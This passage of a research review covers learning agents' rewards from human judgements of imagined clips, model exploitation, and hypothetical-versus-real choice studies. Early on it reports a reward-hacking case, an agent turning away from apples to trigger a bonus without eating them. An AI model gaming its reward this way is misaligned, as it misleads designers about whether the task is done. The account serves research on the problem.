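To find out why the agent sometimes failed, Rahtz and colleagues started the learned simulator from the moment of failure, steered through it with a keyboard, and watched a graph of the predicted reward. They also looked at the plans the agent had considered and rejected. In one run, the agent turned away from an apple in plain view. It had considered a plan that led to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to the apple in the imagined frames.

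Such complete misses were rare. More often, apples appeared and disappeared as the imagined agent moved, and the predicted reward changed with them. Long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. The reward model's predictions could also be slightly too low near an apple, so they never reached 0.7 and the bonus did not trigger. It is difficult to judge distance consistently, especially in blurred clips, so the researchers could not tell how many of these errors came from people's judgements and how many from the clips themselves.

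The bonus led to reward hacking as well. The agent learned to walk close to an apple and then turn sharply away. The apple left its view, the predicted reward dropped, and the agent collected 100 points without eating anything. It could then turn back and do it again. The reward model received only one frame at a time, so it could not distinguish an apple that the agent had eaten from one that was behind the agent.

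The claim of safety before deployment has a further limitation. The learned simulator was not accurate enough for a designer to run the agent in it and watch for accidents, and its scenes did not reliably stay coherent for a whole run. The reward model's error on held-out sketches was also a poor predictor of the agent's performance. The researchers ended up choosing the reward model's settings by trying agents in the actual game, which they acknowledge is not an option for a real-world task. A designer who tuned a robot this way would have to count its accidents during tuning too.

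### Clips from a planner

People can compare clips without judging distances on a scale. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) combines these comparisons with imagined trajectories in a method called MoP-RL. The clips come from the agent's own planning, so MoP-RL doesn't need a separate search to synthesise them.

The planner draws many random sequences of actions, predicts the result of each with the dynamics model, and scores the results with the current reward model. It then draws new sequences that resemble the best ones, and repeats this several times. Early rounds contain varied and often poor behaviour, while the last round contains the behaviour that the reward model currently scores most highly. MoP-RL saves clips from every round and shows people the pairs with the highest information gain. Pairs from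 the last round alone might be too similar for a person to compare.

This agent, unlike ReQueST's, acts in the real environment while it is still learning what the person wants. Although its queries are hypothetical, it could still drive into a ditch between queries because its reward model is only partly trained.

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, a method that learns from comparisons without a dynamics model. In a simple maze, both received 60 comparisons. MoP-RL reached the goal every time after 30 training runs, and PEBBLE needed 200. However, MoP-RL had already used 1,000 runs to train its dynamics model, while PEBBLE's initial exploration took only 150. If each method could reuse this first stage for other people with different preferences, the totals would be equal at five people:

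1,000 + 5 × 30 = 150 + 5 × 200 = 1,150

For one person, MoP-RL therefore needs about three times as many runs as PEBBLE, and it needs fewer in total only when there are six or more people. Its advantage was clearer when the agent had to work from pictures of the maze. MoP-RL then succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts, or 69 per cent with ten imperfect demonstrations, while PEBBLE never succeeded despite many more runs.

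No people took part in these tests. A program that never made mistakes answered the questions, and it skipped pairs that were too close to judge. Liu and colleagues name a user study as future work.

### Clips from a person at the controls

A person who understands the task can also make the clips. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) introduces DROPJ, a method in which someone plays inside the learned dynamics model as if it were the game. The player explores, drives well and badly, and visits unsafe states on purpose. A program then cuts random pairs of clips from these imagined drives, and a person compares them.

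The tests used Car Racing and a harder version with potholes and other cars. To train the dynamics model, the researchers recorded 600 drives in the ordinary game, most of them safe but some deliberately unsafe. They describe training as completely safe, which is true only after the recording stage. For real vehicles, they suggest including controlled failures, such as gently stopping against foam barriers.

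In their implementation, ReQueST took 3 minutes and 14 seconds of computing to synthesise one 50-step clip. Playing in the learned simulator took five minutes in total, for ten drives of about 30 seconds each. The table shows how long each approach took to produce its best model.

| Source of the clips | Time to make the clips | Feedback | Time to give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST's search | 242 minutes of computing | 3,675 labels | 102 minutes |
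| A person playing | 5 minutes of play | 2,205 labels | 61 minutes |
| A person playing | 5 minutes of play | 500 comparisons | 59 minutes |
| A person playing | 5 minutes of play | 500 comparisons with safety reasons | 66 minutes |

A faster computer would shorten the 242 minutes, but the person would still have to wait between rounds because ReQueST uses their answers to each batch of clips to choose the next.

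Human play also led to higher returns than ReQueST's search when both used labels, but the evidence for this is weak (one-sided p = 0.0605). There was no difference in how often the car drove on the grass. The clips from human play were more varied, although ReQueST's search found a few kinds of scene the player missed.

The two sources of clips help reveal different mistakes. A player can show the situations a sensible person thinks of, but cannot know what the reward model has got wrong. ReQueST's high-reward queries show the behaviour the current reward model overrates, which is how the navigation test exposed the false reward beyond the goal. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest starting with human play and adding a few rounds of search where there is enough computing time. This would keep most of the saving and restore a check against reward hacking.

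Whether people gave comparisons or labels mattered more than the source of the clips. Once the person had spent about 20 minutes giving feedback, agents trained on comparisons did considerably better than agents trained on labels that took the same time to give. This agrees with the apple experiment, where the three labels also did worst.

### Adding a reason

In DROPJ, the person also says whether safety was the reason for their choice. For the ordinary driving game, the program asks whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, it counts as the better clip. The person compares the clips directly only if both are safe. This took 7.9 seconds per pair on average, against 7.1 seconds for a plain comparison.

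The reason changes the target that the reward model has to match. If μ is the target and P is the probability that the model gives to a preference for the first clip, the penalty for that pair is

−μ log P − (1 − μ) log(1 − P)

The penalty is lowest when P equals μ. If the first clip is safe and the second is not, μ is 1, and the penalty keeps falling as the first clip's predicted return rises further above the second's. If both are safe and the person prefers the first, μ is 0.75. In the Bradley-Terry model, P is 0.75 when the first clip's predicted return is higher by log 3, or about 1.1, and any wider gap raises the penalty. The reward model therefore learns modest differences between good and better driving and large ones between safe and unsafe driving.

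Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a theorem that such reward models prioritise safety. Their argument is sound about the direction training pushes the model, but it doesn't guarantee how a car will behave on the road.

In the experiments, the car drove more carefully. It slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain comparisons (p = 0.0036) or on comparisons that allowed "equal" as an answer (p = 0.0215). This made it slower, and its return was significantly lower than that of the version that allowed "equal" (p = 0.0058).

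When there is more than one danger, the designer can rank them by giving each its own target. In the harder game, when the researchers lowered the target for potholes from 1 to 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit potholes more often. Lowering the target for grass had the opposite effect. When they reduced the weight on collisions with other cars, the car hit more potholes too, because the collisions pushed it into them.

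The designer chose this ranking. A safe clip always ranks above an unsafe one, however slow the safe clip is, so a person who would accept a moment on the grass to avoid a long delay cannot express that preference.

### How many people is that?

The DROPJ results come mainly from one labeller, with a second person as a check. The significance tests compare ten drives by the best car from each method, so they show that one trained car drives differently from another, but not that other people's answers would produce the same difference. The apple experiment had 20 explorers but only one person sketching in each round.

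The second DROPJ labeller judged the same 600 pairs with safety reasons. Both labellers skipped 172 of them because the picture was wrong or the case unclear. When both answered, they disagreed on 6 of the 293 pairs (2 per cent) in which at least one clip showed an unsafe state, and on 22 of the 97 pairs (23 per cent) in which both clips were safe. The car trained on the second labeller's judgements had a similar return to the one trained on the first's, and it also stayed off the grass.

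This is encouraging, but both labellers understood the rules well, and driving on grass is easy to see. The agreement rate also excludes pairs that either labeller skipped, including many of the hardest.

To see how many errors the method could tolerate, Kazantzidis and colleagues changed some of the answers at random. When 60 per cent of the answers about two safe clips were wrong, the DROPJ car lost some of its return but still kept off the grass. Errors in the safety-critical answers did much more damage. The car's driving held up to some extent with up to 10 per cent of them wrong, but collapsed beyond about 15 per cent. The two labellers disagreed at a rate well below that limit, but this rate doesn't include mistakes they both made, such as overlooking the same danger.

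### When the imagined world is wrong

People can judge only the trajectories that the dynamics model generates, and an agent that plans with the same model will act on the model's errors. This is called *model exploitation* when the errors make a worse policy look better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a dynamics model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment.

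Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the exit of a maze. The corridor to the exit takes seven steps, but the dynamics model wrongly predicts that the agent can walk through a wall and get there in three. The agent expects −3 for the wall and −7 for the corridor, so it chooses the wall. In the real maze, the wall stops the agent, and it stays there losing a point at every step. The reward function is correct, so the failure comes entirely from the predicted movement. This differs from reward hacking, where the reward is wrong even though the predictions can be right.

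*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when an agent can choose from a large set of policies. It also derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid a weaker form of exploitation. The horizon matters because longer plans are more likely to contain a wrong prediction. If each predicted step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a 15-step plan is entirely correct 86 per cent of the time and a 100-step plan only 37 per cent. DROPJ's agent planned 15 steps ahead, and the apple agent planned 100.

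*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) argues that people can favour a clip containing an impossible step instead of marking it down. A person asked which clip shows the better performance may well choose the one where the agent passes through a wall, because it gets to the exit sooner. The reward model then learns to favour such shortcuts, which makes the error in the dynamics model more attractive to the planner.

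ReQueST's realism penalty does little to filter out these errors, because a generative model that wrongly predicts a gap in the wall also assigns a high probability to walking through it. Searching for high-reward clips may even make such errors more common in the clips, since an impossible shortcut is often the fastest way to a reward.

In the apple task, an imagined apple sometimes vanished when the agent reached it and reappeared when the agent backed away. Rahtz and colleagues instructed contractors to treat it as a fresh apple, so the sketches rewarded the agent for approaching it again, although a real apple would have been gone. For scenes too blurred to understand, contractors drew a reward of 0, and DROPJ's labellers could skip a pair. Both rules keep some bad data out of the reward model, but neither corrects the dynamics model, and they work only for errors that a person notices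 and treats as errors.

### Judging what is plausible

Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose asking people which clip is more physically realistic, rather than which is better, and using the answers to correct the dynamics model instead of the reward model. People need no expertise in the task to answer, since almost anyone can see that a solid object should not pass through a wall.

The method reuses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the log probability of the trajectory in place of its return. For a single step, the formula then needs only p(A) and p(B), the probabilities that the dynamics model gives to the two outcomes:

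P(A more realistic) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Suppose the agent walks towards a wall. The dynamics model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the agent passing through it (clip A) and 0.3 to the agent stopping (clip B). The model then predicts that a person will find A more realistic with probability 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds. If the person chooses B, the penalty is −log(1/3), or about 1.1, and training makes passing through less likely relative to stopping.

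RENEW trains several dynamics models and asks more about uncertain states by starting more of its clips where the models' predictions disagree. The test that comes closest to repairing exploitation used mazes. The dynamics models first learned from 500 recorded steps and then received 1,600 judgements of plausibility. The table gives the percentage of steps they predicted correctly.

| Size of maze | Before | After judgements on random steps | After RENEW's judgements |
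|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In the two larger mazes, the two methods' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the advantage of choosing the questions is less certain there. On the puzzle game Sokoban, judgements on random steps made a trained model worse, while RENEW's judgements improved it. But on two simple control tasks with continuous movement, random questions did better when each question compared two candidates.

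A program, not people, made all of these judgements. It knew the real rules, picked whichever prediction was closer to the truth, and never made a mistake. The idea that people could do the same rests on research into intuitive physics showing that even infants expect objects to be solid and to persist. People could plausibly judge predictions about walls, but they may find it much harder to choose between two predictions that are both wrong, or between two slightly different speeds.

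The experiments also measured how accurately the models predicted each step. They did not test whether a planning agent stopped exploiting their errors. Fewer errors should help, but a planner that searches thoroughly needs only one wall that the model wrongly treats as passable, and a maze may still contain several at 97 per cent accuracy.

Judgements of plausibility can repair a dynamics model, but building one from scratch takes far more of them. Learning the rules from nothing took around a million judgements to do about as well as 1,000 recorded steps. At 7.1 seconds each, the time a plain comparison took in the driving tests, a million judgements would take nearly 2,000 hours. The 1,600 judgements in the maze test would take about three hours, which is reasonable where recording a real failure would be dangerous.

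### From games to real robots

Neither Rahtz and colleagues nor Kazantzidis and colleagues tested their methods on a physical robot, and both name this as a next step. Rahtz and colleagues expected better image generation to remove much of the difficulty. Video models have since become far more realistic, but their output can still show impossible events.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite recent tests of such models. Kang and colleagues (2025) found that video models trained at scale reproduce cases similar to their training data rather than learning general physical rules. Motamed and colleagues (2026) found that even large models generate videos that violate basic mechanics, in which objects pass through one another or vanish. *WorldModelBench* (2025) collected 67,000 human judgements of generated videos and found that such violations are widespread and that people identify them reliably.

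The last finding supports using people to catch obvious errors, but the errors that matter to a robot may not be obvious. For example, a clip might show a mug sliding across the table when a robot pushes it, although in reality the push would have tipped it over. Both outcomes are physically possible, so a person has no reason to reject the clip and may carefully judge an outcome that the robot's action would not have caused. A reward model trained on that judgement might score sliding mugs correctly while the planner is still wrong about how to make one slide.

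To find this kind of error, researchers have to carry out the same actions in both worlds and compare the results. Rahtz and colleagues did this in their game, setting predicted frames beside real ones for sequences of up to 300 actions. With a robot, each comparison needs a real run, so the check is hardest to do for the dangerous actions that hypothetical clips were meant to replace. Training on more video does not remove the need for recordings of real robots. Kazantzidis and colleagues point out that V-JEPA 2 (Assran and colleagues, 2025) still needed refinement on such recordings after training on more than a million hours of video.

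Kazantzidis and colleagues' tests on altered tracks suggest how an agent might behave when the real world differs from the recordings. Their car coped when the road was wider, or when either the road or the grass changed colour. When both changed colour, it drove much worse, probably because the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger. The people who judged the clips would have recognised a road of any colour, but they never had to show this in their answers.

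## Do people choose in reality as they answer in hypothetical cases?

Even if a clip is realistic and easy to follow, a person may judge it differently from how they would choose if something depended on the answer. Economists have studied this gap for decades, because governments want to know how much a clean river is worth to people who have never had to pay for one. More recently, psychologists have begun to test for it in moral choices. What these studies compared matters, because survey answers can match real choices on average but not for each individual, or rank the options correctly but get the amounts wrong.

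### Promises to pay

*Hypothetical bias* is a systematic difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice has real consequences. In a typical experiment, one group says how much it would pay for an item, and a second group must pay what it offers. If the first group says it would pay £13.50 on average and the second pays £10, the ratio of stated to actual value is 1.35.

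*A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) compared the values people stated in hypothetical cases with their actual values, and found a median ratio of 1.35 in 83 comparisons from 28 studies. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) pooled 29 experiments and found that people overstated values by a factor of about three. A later analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, found a factor of two.

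These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a few studies find very large gaps, which raise the mean far more than the median. If five studies found ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 2 and 10, the median would be 1.35 but the mean would be 3.1. Murphy and colleagues found a similarly lopsided distribution. The average also depends on how researchers combine the studies. In a review by Kanya and colleagues (2019), stated payments were 3.2 times actual ones on average, with ratios ranging from 0.7, where actual payments exceeded stated ones, to 11.8. When they combined the studies in a formal meta-analysis, the ratio fell to 1.79.

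Murphy and colleagues also included only studies that used the same method to obtain hypothetical and real values, whereas Kanya and colleagues found important differences between the hypothetical and real surveys in the studies they reviewed. If a researcher posts a questionnaire to households but sells the item to students in a laboratory, the ratio between the two values reflects the different people and setting as well as the change from imaginary to real money.

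The bias also depends on what people are valuing. List and Gallet found less of it for private goods than for public ones, such as a protected wetland. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, by Schmidt and Bijmolt, covers 77 studies with more than 24,000 hypothetical responses and puts the average overstatement for ordinary consumer goods at only 21 per cent. Experience may explain part of this, because people who buy coffee every day know roughly what they will pay for it, while very few have experience of buying a wetland. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias* (2012) reports that models built on standard economic theory predict the size of the bias poorly, but improve substantially when they include task familiarity and contextual cues.

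### Amounts and trade-offs

For a designer teaching a car to drive, it is more useful to know how the passenger trades a smoother ride against a quicker one than to know what good driving is worth in pounds, which the designer seldom needs. Economists study such trade-offs with *choice experiments*, in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once, such as two buses with different fares, journey times and chances of a seat.

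Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues' two-part review, *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), found mixed evidence that hypothetical choices differ from real ones. Experiments on health often showed a negligible bias, while those on transport and consumer goods commonly showed a significant one. In many studies, people overstated how much they would pay in total and how often they would buy anything, but their trade-offs between features matched their real ones after researchers adjusted for differences in how consistently people chose.

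Suppose a bus passenger says in a survey that they would pay £4 to save 20 minutes and £2 for a guaranteed seat, but would really pay £2 and £1. A bus company that relied on the survey would expect twice the revenue it got, but it would still be right that the passenger values the 20 minutes twice as much as the seat. Similarly, a car that learns from comparisons of clips could get a passenger's priorities right even if every stated amount is too high, as long as they are all too high by the same factor.

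The exception is a feature whose drawback the person doesn't experience while answering. If the passenger in the survey doubles the value of comfort but not of money, the ratio between them is wrong. Similarly, a person who watches a ten-second clip of a slow, careful drive doesn't arrive late, so they might give too little weight to time. The economic evidence doesn't guarantee that their answers match how they would trade time against other features in a real drive.

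Haghani and colleagues also warn that researchers define the bias in so many ways that nobody can measure it consistently across choice experiments. Some compare the average amount, others the share of people who buy, and others the weight on each feature. The hypothetical and real conditions can match on one of these measures and differ greatly on another. For example, the same share of people may buy a product in both conditions, but a price cut may attract many more buyers in the survey than in the shop.

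Asking people to make choices instead of naming amounts does not remove the bias. Murphy and colleagues found that choice-based questions reduced it, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which infer the price people would pay from their choices or rankings, overstated that price more than asking for it directly did. Marketing researchers had assumed the opposite. The result applies to the price of consumer goods and doesn't show that people rank the goods incorrectly.

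### Warnings, certainty and consequences

Researchers have tried three main remedies. In the first, called *cheap talk*, they warn people before the survey that respondents tend to promise more than they pay. In the second, they ask people afterwards how certain they are of their answers. In the third, they tell people that their answers will have consequences, for instance that the council will use the results to decide whether to build the park.

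Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would pay £10 for a park pass, and 40 of those answer the certainty question with 8 out of 10 or higher. With a cut-off of 8, the researcher treats the other 20 as refusals and predicts 40 sales instead of 60. If 39 people later buy a pass, the corrected prediction is very close. But a cut-off of 7 might have given a prediction of 50, and a cut-off of 9 only 25. The researcher can find the right cut-off only by comparing the answers with real sales.

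*Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) screened more than 500 articles and analysed 131 studies. All three remedies reduced the bias, as did choice experiments. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, stressing to people that their honest answers mattered cut the gap by 95 per cent. That figure is an average across studies that differ in many other ways, so a designer who does the same with a new group may not get the same reduction.

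Warnings had produced mixed results before this, and Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, suggest this is because a warning works better when the bias is larger. If people would have overstated by only 5 per cent, a warning can correct little, and a researcher who does not also collect real payments may conclude that warnings are useless. Warnings worked better for public goods, and when the researcher also reminded people of their budget and of other things they could buy.

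A remedy that corrects the average can still leave individual answers inaccurate. Suppose Ann and Ben each say they would pay £20, but Ann would really pay £5 and Ben £15. A warning that makes both say £10 gives the right total, but each answer is still wrong by £5 and the difference between them is hidden. This is good enough for a council that needs to know whether a park will pay for itself, but much less useful to an agent that serves Ann.

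Haghani and colleagues recommend that every choice experiment use at least one remedy, but they point out that each addresses only some of the causes of the bias. For example, a respondent who overstates to please the interviewer needs a different correction from one who forgets that they have rent to pay.

### Money against another person's pain

Stated and real choices also differed widely in an experiment on harming others for money. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each participant a £20 note and said that another volunteer, whom the participant had just met, was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could spend part of £1 to weaken the next shock or the full £1 to prevent it. A random draw at the end multiplied the remaining money by up to ten, so a participant who spent nothing could leave with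 £200.

The other volunteer was working with the researchers, and the participants watched recordings of real shocks, believing they were live. The 20 participants kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. A separate group of 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said what they would do. They kept an imaginary £1.53 on average, and only 7 per cent kept anything. The difference is about two standard deviations (d = 2.05), which is very large by the standards of psychology.

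When the researchers described the experiment to 88 other people, 74 per cent wrongly predicted that participants would keep less money if the shocks were real.

The groups were small, and the two tasks differed in more than whether the choice was real. In the written version, people said whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it at the other volunteer's expense. Participants in the real version made 20 small decisions, and could compromise each time by spending 40 or 50 pence. FeldmanHall and colleagues also recruited these participants for a study of economic decisions, which may have encouraged them to think about money.

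A second experiment shows how much these details mattered, using three more hypothetical versions, each closer to the real one. The first was a longer description. In the second, people worked through all 20 rounds on a computer. In the third, 15 people also met the other volunteer and felt a mild sample shock, but had to imagine the money and the shocks they would inflict. People kept significantly more money with each step, and in the last version they kept about as much as the people with real money (p = .91). A comparison of 15 people with 20 could miss a moderate difference, but was unlikely to miss one as large as the original gap.

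Most of the gap therefore seems to have come from details missing from the short description, and knowing that nothing was at stake made little difference once people could picture the situation. This is encouraging for a method that shows people clips, since a clip supplies details that a sentence does not. However, the experiment cannot show whether an individual's answer predicts what they would do, because nobody took part in both the hypothetical and the real version.

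### Mice on the tracks

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, turned the trolley problem into an apparently real choice. A student entered a laboratory with two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No shock followed when the timer ran out.

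Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16 per cent did not press the button. Among 83 others who read about the same situation, 34 per cent said they would not press it (p = .017). People were more willing to harm one to spare five when the choice was real, so a learner that relied on the hypothetical answers would have overestimated how many of them were deontologists.

One or two weeks before their visit, the students in the real condition had also rated, on a five-point scale, how appropriate it was to sacrifice one to save several in ten similar imaginary dilemmas. Bostyn and colleagues tested whether each student's ratings predicted what that student did. Each extra point multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 1.35, but this effect was not statistically significant (p = .406). In the group that only imagined the mice, each extra point multiplied the odds of saying yes by 2.14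 (p = .030).

These results don't show that hypothetical answers predict only other hypothetical answers. An estimate of 1.35 with that p-value has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.7 to 2.7, which contains 2.14. Evans and Brandt tested the difference between the two groups directly and found that it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept this in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, and acknowledge that the study was far too small for such a test, though they still think the answers had little predictive value.

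Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data with a measure that subtracts a student's rating of how appropriate it was to do nothing from their rating of how appropriate the sacrifice was. This measure predicted the real choice, but the result was only marginally significant. Bostyn and Roets object that the two ratings may reflect separate attitudes and that subtracting one from the other discards information.

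The students' answers did predict how they experienced the decision. For each extra point in favour of sacrifice, those who pressed the button did so 1.4 seconds sooner. Students overall also reported 0.6 points less doubt and 0.7 points less discomfort, on seven-point scales, for each extra point. Their answers evidently reflected something they cared about, even if it did not determine whether they pressed the button.

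It is also unclear how real the choice felt. On average, the students said afterwards that they had been 55 per cent sure no shock would come. Only 12 had been completely sure, most felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the sceptics did not change the results. Still, a student who thinks the machine is probably switched off is making a partly hypothetical choice.

The direction of the gap also varies. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford point out that they got the opposite result in an earlier experiment, where the decision affected meals for children. Bostyn and Roets reply that a donated meal, provided by the experiment itself on another continent and weeks later, differs from a shock to an animal in the same room. Both sides may be right. If so, a designer cannot correct for the gap by always shifting people's answers towards sacrifice.

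### Do a person's answers predict that person's acts?

Two later studies found more support for hypothetical answers. Bostyn's team repeated the experiment with human targets and real shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. Their answers to traditional dilemmas "moderately" predicted what they did. Bostyn's essay for general readers, *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, describes the connection as only very modest. Hypothetical answers clearly carry some information about what people will do, but too little to be treated as a forecast.

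In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the trolley tracks with other participants' money. Each bag on a track stood for somebody's $1 bonus, and the person at the lever decided which bags the trolley would destroy. The 301 participants had answered hypothetical trolley questions in another study four to five years earlier. In a preregistered test, those earlier answers significantly predicted their new choices. Some personality traits that had been associated with the hypothetical choices did not predict the real ones in the same way.

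It is impressive that any connection lasted so long, but only a dollar was at stake, and the person at the lever could not lose their own money. About 80 per cent of the participants also came from the two ends of a personality scale, which could make the connection look stronger than it would be among ordinary people. Careless answering may also explain part of the connection. Some scenarios have an obvious right answer, such as not diverting the trolley from an empty track onto someone's money, and people who answer without much thought may get these wrong in both studies. Dickinson found that people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection made fewer of these wrong choices.

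*Beyond Trolleyology* calls the evidence on prediction "rather mixed" and identifies a weakness in much of it. Many studies measure a person's behaviour only once, and a single act depends heavily on chance. A standard formula shows how much this matters:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the answers × reliability of the acts)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects lasting differences between people. In the mouse study, it was 0.86 for the ten dilemmas. Suppose it is 0.2 for a single button press, and the true correlation between what people value and how they tend to act is 0.6. A researcher would observe a correlation of only 0.25. Averaging ten acts per person would raise the reliability to about 0.71 and the observed correlation to 0.47.

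People's answers can therefore correlate weakly with a single act but much more strongly with their general tendencies. This helps an agent that will make thousands of decisions on somebody's behalf, because it needs to know the tendency. The reliability of 0.2 is invented, though, and the studies described here do not establish the true correlation.

### Where surveys matched real decisions

The best evidence in favour of hypothetical questions comes from Swiss votes on citizenship applications. Some municipalities used to decide by referendum whether foreign residents could become citizens, and voters received an official description of each applicant beforehand. In *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments against Real-World Behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) asked a representative sample of the same population to decide on invented applicants with the same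 kinds of characteristics. They compared how much each characteristic, such as country of origin, affected decisions in the survey and in the votes.

When people judged two applicants side by side in the survey, the estimated effects of applicants' characteristics were on average within 2 percentage points of those in the real votes. If a characteristic reduced support by 10 points in the referendums, the survey would typically have shown a reduction of between 8 and 12. Other question formats were less accurate.

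This task resembles the judgement of trajectories more closely than the economic experiments do. The voters judged someone else's case from a description, in private, without having to pay anything. Survey respondents could do the same under nearly the same conditions. But the comparison concerns the population as a whole, so it doesn't show that a particular resident would have voted as they answered. Individual errors could have cancelled out.

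When people's answers differ from their choices, researchers may be able to learn how the two are related. In *Non-Choice Evaluations Predict Behavioral Responses to Changes in Economic Conditions*, Bernheim, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2013) collected people's evaluations of many products along with real choices. They estimated the relationship between the two across products and used it to predict choices in situations for which they had only evaluations. In a laboratory experiment, this method accurately estimated how demand would respond to price, in conditions where standard methods failed or did not apply.

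In the simplest version of the idea, the researcher assumes only that people exaggerate by the same proportion each time, and does not need to know why. Suppose 60 per cent of people say they would buy one product and 40 per cent do, while 30 per cent say they would buy another and 20 per cent do. Real purchases are two thirds of stated ones in both cases, so if 45 per cent say they would buy a third product, the prediction is 30 per cent.

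Similarly, Hu said in an Ohio State University press release, *In surveys, people say* (2018), that he would like to develop an app that uses the type of study, the participants and the kind of good to estimate the bias in hypothetical answers. Correcting answers about a new case in this way requires data on real choices in similar cases.

### The same question on another day

If people answer the same hypothetical question differently at different times, their answers cannot consistently match their real choices, whatever the stakes. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each participant judged the same cases in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changing. On controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. Changes were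 more common when people answered slowly and when they found the decision difficult.

The earlier trolley calculation assumed that an answer matches the conductor's values nine times in ten. Someone whose answers varied independently at that rate would contradict themselves between two sessions 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so instability at the top of this range fits that assumption. The fit does not confirm the assumption, because a person can also give the same mistaken answer in every session, and repeating the question would not reveal that error.

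Keswani and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a study of more than 400 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answer to the same kidney case around 6 to 20 per cent of the time. Sometimes the pattern of answers also shifted, as if the person had begun to weigh the patients' characteristics differently, and models trained on earlier answers predicted later ones less well. An agent that treats all changes alike will either average a person's old view with their new one or mistake their slips for new views.

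Real choices vary as well. In Bostyn's experiment with human targets, participants watched the shocks and then faced the same decision again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn writes that the first choice did not predict the second. Both findings can be true if, for example, about four fifths of the group chose a given option the first time, about four fifths chose it the second time, and each person's two choices were unrelated.

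These participants were consistent, because one person or pair had already suffered by the second round, and that changed what was fair. A reward function can represent this only if the state includes who has received a shock so far. If the state includes only the two people on one side and the one on the other, the learner would treat the switch as an error.

### Predicting oneself and judging an agent

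In most of these experiments, people predict their own behaviour, such as what they would pay or whether they would press the button, and the researcher checks the prediction. A person who labels a clip for ReQueST instead judges what an agent does. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) make a similar point in defence of trolley problems. Few people will ever face such a choice, but everybody judges those who do, and hypothetical cases can reveal how. Bostyn and Roets agree that such judgements are worth studying even if they don't predict behaviour.

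On this view, a real choice that differs from the hypothetical answer does not show that the answer was wrong. The participants who kept £12.52 while a stranger received shocks may have done something they would not defend. If a household robot learned its owner's objective from those 20 rounds, it would let a visitor suffer to make its owner slightly richer. Most owners would presumably prefer a robot that acts on the written answers. People can want an agent to behave better than they do. For example, several drivers in Basu and colleagues' study preferred a more defensive driving style than their own.

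One argument for relying on real choices is that, as Bostyn and colleagues suggest, a wish to appear virtuous may influence hypothetical answers more than behaviour. Generosity in a questionnaire costs nothing, and the owner who endorsed a self-sacrificing robot may feel differently after it has given away a month's wages. On this argument, people first consider the cost when they make the real decision.

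People facing a real choice can also think of considerations that a description leaves out. When asked to explain their decisions, some of Bostyn's participants said that two people in pain at least have each other, while the third would suffer alone. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim. People might well stand by these reasons afterwards, but counting how many are hurt leaves them out.

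People's judgements of what someone else should do can also differ between imagined and real cases. In a 2014 study, *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, people said whether somebody in a game-show version of the trolley problem *should* press the button. When the researchers staged a small version of the game, more people said yes if the person at the button was a player than if that person was an audience member. Among people who only imagined the game, more said yes for the audience member. The researchers suggest that being present puts people in a "hot" emotional state that they cannot foresee in a "cold" one. If so, someone watching a clip of a near miss would be in a cold state, unlike the passenger.

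Whether the hot or the cold judgement deserves more weight depends on whether the real situation adds information or pressure. A passenger who feels how frightening a fast bend is has learned something about the consequences, so the judgement made in the car is better evidence. A passenger who is late and shouts at the car to jump a red light is under pressure, and may later be glad that it didn't. Real situations often add both information and pressure. The chance of £200 tempted FeldmanHall and colleagues' participants, but it may also have made them realise how much they needed the money.

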